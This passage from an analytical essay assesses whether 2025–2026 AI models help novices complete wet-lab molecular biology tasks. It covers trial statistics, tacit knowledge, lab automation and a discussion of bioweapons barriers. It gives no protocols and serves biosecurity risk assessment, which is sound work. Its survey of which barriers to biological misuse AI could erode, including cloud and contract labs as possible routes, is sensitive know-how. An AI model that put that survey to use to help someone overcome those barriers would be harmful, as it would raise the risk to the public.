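Active Site's laboratory trial used newer models than the Los Alamos pilot and again found no significant gain, but the pilot was too small for this to count as much of a retest. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* mentions a large laboratory study that the forum, an industry body, is funding with the charity Sentinel Bio. Both also funded Active Site's trial, so this is probably the same study. The mid-2025 result has therefore not been tested, let alone confirmed, with 2026 models.

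Repeating the trial at the same size would reliably detect an effect only if it had become large. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated this with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold rise from 6.6% would take the completion rate to 33%, which a trial with 150 people would almost certainly detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, researchers would need more than 500 people, or a more sensitive measure such as how many steps each person completes.

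## Whether biology's physical steps weaken the analogy

Predicting what a repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial would find requires knowing why the first trial turned out as it did. The reversals in hacking, mathematics and forecasting all came on tasks that software could do from start to finish. Critics give several reasons why laboratory work is different: experiments are slow, an agent cannot handle materials, somebody has to obtain those materials, part of the skill is tacit, and models have less data to learn from. Better models could remove some of these obstacles but would hardly affect others.

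### Slow feedback

An agent attacking a simulated network usually learns within seconds whether a command worked, and trying again uses almost no resources. A biology experiment can take days and uses up materials. A laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need more than a year to match the 384 attempts that Nvidia's system made at each olympiad problem in its first round.

But a better model may need fewer attempts. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes GPT-5 trying to make a common, harmless laboratory procedure more efficient. The model proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and sent back the results without adding ideas. Each cycle took one or two days. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

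Most of that gain did not depend on feedback. GPT-5 improved one part of the procedure 2.6-fold over five rounds and 44 tests. For the other part, it proposed 13 changes in a single round, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. A model that knows enough biology can therefore partly make up for slow experiments by choosing good ones at the start.

The scientists measured each change only once at first, and many of the most promising changes did less well when retested. Noise like this is a bigger problem when each repeat takes a day. The project also started from a procedure that already worked in the hands of trained scientists. A novice whose experiment keeps failing has a harder problem, because the result may not show which step went wrong.

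Models might also save time by predicting results well enough that researchers can skip some experiments. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which is too few results to measure a model's accuracy well.

### A person in place of the agent

RAND's agents needed almost nothing from a user, but in a laboratory a novice has to act as the model's eyes and hands.

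Cameras could do some of the observing that lab work requires. In the 2025 trial, people who uploaded more images did no better on the easiest core task, according to Hong and colleagues, though models at the time may have been poor at interpreting them. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes BioBasicsBench, a new set of 100 tasks that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ligo took from real experiments. It tests whether models can interpret laboratory images and instrument readings, which a novice may not know how to describe.

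A model that can see a mistake can tell the novice to start again before several more days are lost, which makes it more like an agent checking its own work. Better vision would not improve the novice's manual skill, and how much it helps depends on whether mistakes are visible when they happen.

### Materials and equipment

The 2025 trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, so it did not test whether novices could obtain these themselves. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could have set up a working laboratory or finished a complete project alone.

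So even a positive result in a repeat of the trial would leave one obstacle untested. AI can help someone work out what to buy, but in 2025 it only helped the AI group request its first materials sooner than the internet group did. The two groups chose correct materials at about the same rate.

One reply is that a person doesn't need to own a laboratory, because contract research organisations do experiments for paying clients and cloud laboratories run them by remote instruction. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes the SecureBio and RAND researchers who studied the trial's transcripts. They argue that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders and on AI agents that misuse contract and cloud laboratories.

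Outsourcing an experiment removes the user's need for laboratory skill, but the company that runs it can check who its customers are and refuse an order. This barrier depends on the checks that companies and governments maintain, so the speed at which models improve at biology is a poor guide to how long it will last.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Critics rely most heavily on tacit knowledge, a term that covers several different things. Jia and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

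Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but often isn't, or is hard to find. An experienced cook may know that a particular oven runs hot but never have mentioned it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the laboratory equivalent as "all the little decisions and troubleshooting steps" that go into bench work. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the balance needed to ride a bicycle, and people acquire it mainly through practice. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together, such as an experienced surgical team.

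AI could lower some tacit-knowledge barriers more than others. A model can supply weak tacit knowledge if the information is in its training data or the model can work it out. It can tell a novice how to practise a physical skill, but the novice still has to practise. Communal knowledge is a barrier mainly for projects that need many people, and a model could lower that barrier by answering questions that would otherwise require a specialist.

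### The historical case

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the weapons proliferation researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the fullest historical argument that the need for expertise and organisation limits the development of biological weapons. It compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. Money, materials and written instructions did not guarantee success. For example, when Soviet scientists moved work to a new site, they had detailed documents but still needed help from people who had already done the work elsewhere.

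Organisation also mattered. Secrecy kept teams from sharing what they had learned, and poor management could waste the knowledge a programme already had. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members but failed to make an effective biological weapon. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses the same line of argument to conclude that governments should concentrate on stopping people from acquiring expertise and joining the stages of development together, rather than turn first to regulating each new technology.

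The history is good evidence that written information alone was often not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a model, unlike a document, can answer questions and examine a photograph of a failed experiment. A secretive group could also consult a model running on its own computers without exposing its plans to an outside expert. But a model cannot make managers competent or give one team the knowledge that another gained and never recorded.

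There were few historical programmes, and many had goals beyond a single successful experiment. A state that needs reliable production over many years faces organisational problems that a small group with a modest aim might avoid. The cases therefore support caution about forecasts that a novice with a chatbot could run a whole programme, but they are weaker evidence on whether a novice could complete one laboratory task.

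Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue the opposite. They cite a historical case as evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, and conclude from tests that AI models can already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. But a novice may be unable to carry out a model's guidance even when it is correct. The low completion rates in the 2025 trial are more direct evidence of what novices can carry out.

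### How quickly novices learn

Jia and colleagues support their claim that basic laboratory skills come quickly with estimates of how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
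| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biology. These numbers show that laboratory skill is not rare. But most of those students had equipment, teachers and classmates to copy, so their success is weaker evidence about what someone working alone could do.

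Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, quotes two further steps in the argument. The first is that competence "does not mean perfection", since people with imperfect technique may still get usable results. The second is that the simplest ways to cause harm need less sophistication than people tend to assume, so a novice may never need the judgment that takes years to develop. Jia and colleagues do not claim that someone who learns basic skills could immediately develop a weapon.

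They also say history shows that a lack of laboratory skills is not what holds novices back, which appears to contradict Ouagrham-Gormley. The two positions are partly compatible, because a group can have adequate technique and still fail if it chooses a poor approach or cannot coordinate its work. If these programmes failed for those reasons, better laboratory training would not have saved them, but better judgment and organisation might have.

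The 2025 trial partly tests the learning times. Its 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and nobody taught the participants any techniques. In that time, 55% of the internet group completed the easiest core task. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on careful handling and judging by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that many novices can pick up manual skills within weeks and without AI.

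The results for the whole sequence are less favourable to that view, since only about 6% of participants finished all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low rate to the tasks' difficulty, the short time and the participants' inexperience. It also notes that the chance of finishing all three is the product of the chances for each. Moderate difficulty at every stage can therefore produce a very low completion rate. For example, somebody with a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks would have a 6.4% chance of finishing them all.

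This is consistent with the table above, in which a whole procedure takes weeks to months. Four weeks of practice is near the bottom of that range, and a determined person could continue longer. But the trial does not show that more time would have been enough. Participants also had an easier job than someone attempting a real project, because they did each task separately and never had to combine them into one continuous project.

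The participants may have preferred YouTube because video shows how a movement should look, which a written answer conveys badly. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the user sees, as one way for AI to teach by demonstration. That would improve how people receive advice, and it could help even if the underlying models stopped getting better.

### What the transcripts show

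Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the low completion rates came from novices failing at the physical work by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for combining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

The original trial counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right components, even if the participant had also asked for several wrong ones. By that standard, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in their last attempt.

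| Stage reached | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

31 of the 60 went into their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. On the original count, the success rate at the bench would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%. The models had often given wrong advice about the plan, so bad information explains part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill.

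Suppose the models had given everyone a workable plan and everyone had followed it. If all 60 had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12:

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25.

This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may have been more careful or able than the rest, and so better at the physical work too. If the other 31 had succeeded only half as often, the total would have been about 18. The 41% rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which would put the total between roughly 20 and 30 even if the two groups were equally skilled.

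Using the last attempt could also make success at the bench look more common than it was. Someone might have started with a workable plan, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to a plan that could not work. Rodriguez and colleagues would count that person as a planning failure, which would remove a failure of technique from the calculation. They say the rate "could be as high as" 41% and acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed for other reasons anyway.

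The largest gap is that Rodriguez and colleagues did not trace the internet group's plans in the same way. That group completed this task slightly more often than the AI group. The models may have led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, or may only have failed to correct mistakes that both groups were making. The estimate of 25 successes describes what might have happened with perfect advice, and estimating uplift would require comparing it with what people did without AI.

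Fixing this one step would probably not have changed the trial's main result either. Of the 12 people with AI who completed the task, four also completed the other two core tasks. If 25 had completed it and the same third had completed the other two, about eight people would have finished the whole sequence. A significant difference from the internet group's five would have required 13.

### Newer models on the same questions

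Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice participants received with advice from 2026 models. The newer models recommended the right components and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones, and their advice on these questions was more accurate. They also handled badly worded questions better, which matters because novices often do not know what information to give a model.

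On this step, biology resembles software because the early models failed at a problem that can be solved on a computer, and newer ones solve it. Unavoidable physical difficulty therefore does not explain the whole null result.

However, the researchers chose this step because they expected models to be useful there and could easily check the answers, so it is a favourable example and does not represent laboratory work as a whole. They also tested the models' advice without asking new participants to act on it. Some doctors in the 2023 diagnosis trial failed to benefit from a model that could produce the right answers, and novices at a bench could similarly fail to use good advice.

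### Less data to learn from

Models have learned to program from huge amounts of public code, and a computer can generate more exercises and check the answers automatically. Laboratory papers and written procedures, however, mostly leave out the small movements and corrections that made an experiment work. A model may therefore be much better at explaining why a method works than at noticing that someone is holding a tool wrongly.

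Models can sometimes recover unwritten knowledge from records of what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of maths teachers responding to pupils' mistakes and asked it to write out the steps behind good responses. Novice tutors who read the model's guidance wrote better responses than novices who read guidance based on interviews with expert teachers. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. The model's guidance evidently included some knowledge that the teachers had but could not explain.

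But most laboratory skill, unlike tutoring by text, leaves no complete written record. Companies are starting to record more of it. Turner (2026), in *August 2026 links #2*, quotes a *New York Times* report on Transfyr, which records video, sound and sensor readings in laboratories and tracks supplies down to the batch numbers of gloves. Such data could help models learn why the same experiment works for one scientist and fails for another. Collecting this data takes real experiments, so the supply will grow more slowly than that of data a computer can generate.

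A shortage of data is a reason to expect slower progress on manual skills, but it does not set a permanent limit. It also matters less for a novice who needs to know what to do than for a robot that has to carry out each movement.

### Laboratory automation

If a robot did the physical work, an agent could run an experiment much as it runs a hacking attempt, and the novice's clumsiness would no longer matter. In the tests described earlier, models wrote perfect code for a laboratory robot. Whether machines can carry out the work reliably and without expert support is a harder question.

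As part of OpenAI's project with GPT-5, engineers built a robot that carried out procedures written in plain English. They used it to test an original procedure against an improved version. The improved version was 2.13 times as good as the original when the robot did the work and 2.39 times as good when human scientists did, so the robot's results were a reliable guide to which version was better. But its yields were about a tenth of what the scientists achieved, which may be enough for comparing methods but much too low for making something.

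In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 control of a robot arm at a laboratory bench. The agent wrote its own programs and checked each step with cameras and ordinary instruments, which partly solves the problem of not knowing where an experiment went wrong. It also saved useful programs for later runs, although the model itself did not change.

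The agent's first run at pouring a set amount of liquid took over 21 minutes and cost $8.79. The third run, with a different amount and the cup in a new place, took less than nine minutes and cost $2.30. The agent later combined programs from several tasks into a four-hour procedure that made two samples of a material. One sample matched a handmade version on the property the researchers measured, and the other scored higher.

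Xu and colleagues estimate that the types of operation in their five tasks make up 63% of the operations in a collection of 279 biochemistry procedures. This does not show that the robot could do 63% of biochemistry, because they count pouring a liquid as the same type of operation whether the liquid is water or something easily spoiled, and none of the tasks involved living material. A human operator also refilled supplies, swapped containers and changed cables when the agent asked.

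Other systems that Xu and colleagues cite show that robots' performance is still uneven. One took two hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and three and a half minutes to do it again. In another study, experts judged that only about a quarter of 607 procedures sent to an automated chemistry laboratory could be carried out as written.

These results resemble software in one respect. Once an agent has written a program that works on a given machine, anyone with the same machine may be able to copy it, so one success can spread quickly. People cannot copy manual skill this way. Unlike with ordinary software, however, each new bench, container or instrument may need fresh testing, and every test takes time and materials.

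*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a more complete system, AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. A user of such a laboratory needs less practical skill than someone working by hand. But people built, configured and stocked the AutoDNA laboratory, and they stepped in when some equipment failed. Turner notes that the work neither shows that novices could do anything dangerous nor measures how much help they would get.

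With AutoDNA, the expertise lies with the people who run the laboratory rather than with the user. This is very convenient for legitimate scientists, but it also means that someone with harmful aims would need access through an institution that can monitor requests. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist quoted in press coverage of the study, questioned whether the system had enough human oversight.

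OpenAI's simulated laboratory project for GPT-6.2 Astra, designed by Sequitur Research, tests the planning side of this work. The model had to plan changes to three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. A good score would be evidence that a model can manage a long project and respond to setbacks. It would not show that real equipment would behave the same way, because a simulation contains only the faults its designers thought to include.

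### Which steps should follow the software pattern

Laboratory work mixes steps that resemble the software cases with steps that do not, and the evidence differs for each.

| Part of the work | Likely to follow the software pattern? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information and planning | Yes | 2026 models already correct mistakes that mid-2025 models made |
| Using specialist software | Yes | Agents can do the work directly |
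| Interpreting images and readings | Probably | A model can do this if the user gives it a good record |
| Manual technique | Only partly | Advice helps, but people still need practice |
| Diagnosing unfamiliar failures | More slowly | Each idea may need another experiment |
| Waiting for results | No | Better advice reduces repeats, not the length of each one |
| Obtaining materials and equipment | No | Access depends on money, suppliers and rules |
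| Work by robots | In well-equipped laboratories | Programs can be copied, but people still build and maintain the equipment |

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialist biology software, and found that they could manage the first steps. Lee and colleagues call for further tests of whether agents can use these programs to design things. That question belongs with the software cases, and researchers could retest it cheaply with each new model, but they would still need a laboratory to find out whether a design works.

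The physical objection is therefore strongest against the claim that biology as a whole will follow the same path as hacking. It is a weak reason to doubt that better models will remove some of the causes of the 2025 null result, since at least one of those causes was bad advice on a task that involved no physical work. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what happens after a novice has a good plan. Even in the favourable calculation from the transcripts, 17 of the 29 people who reached that point still failed, and nobody has yet measured how many of them a 2026 model could have helped.
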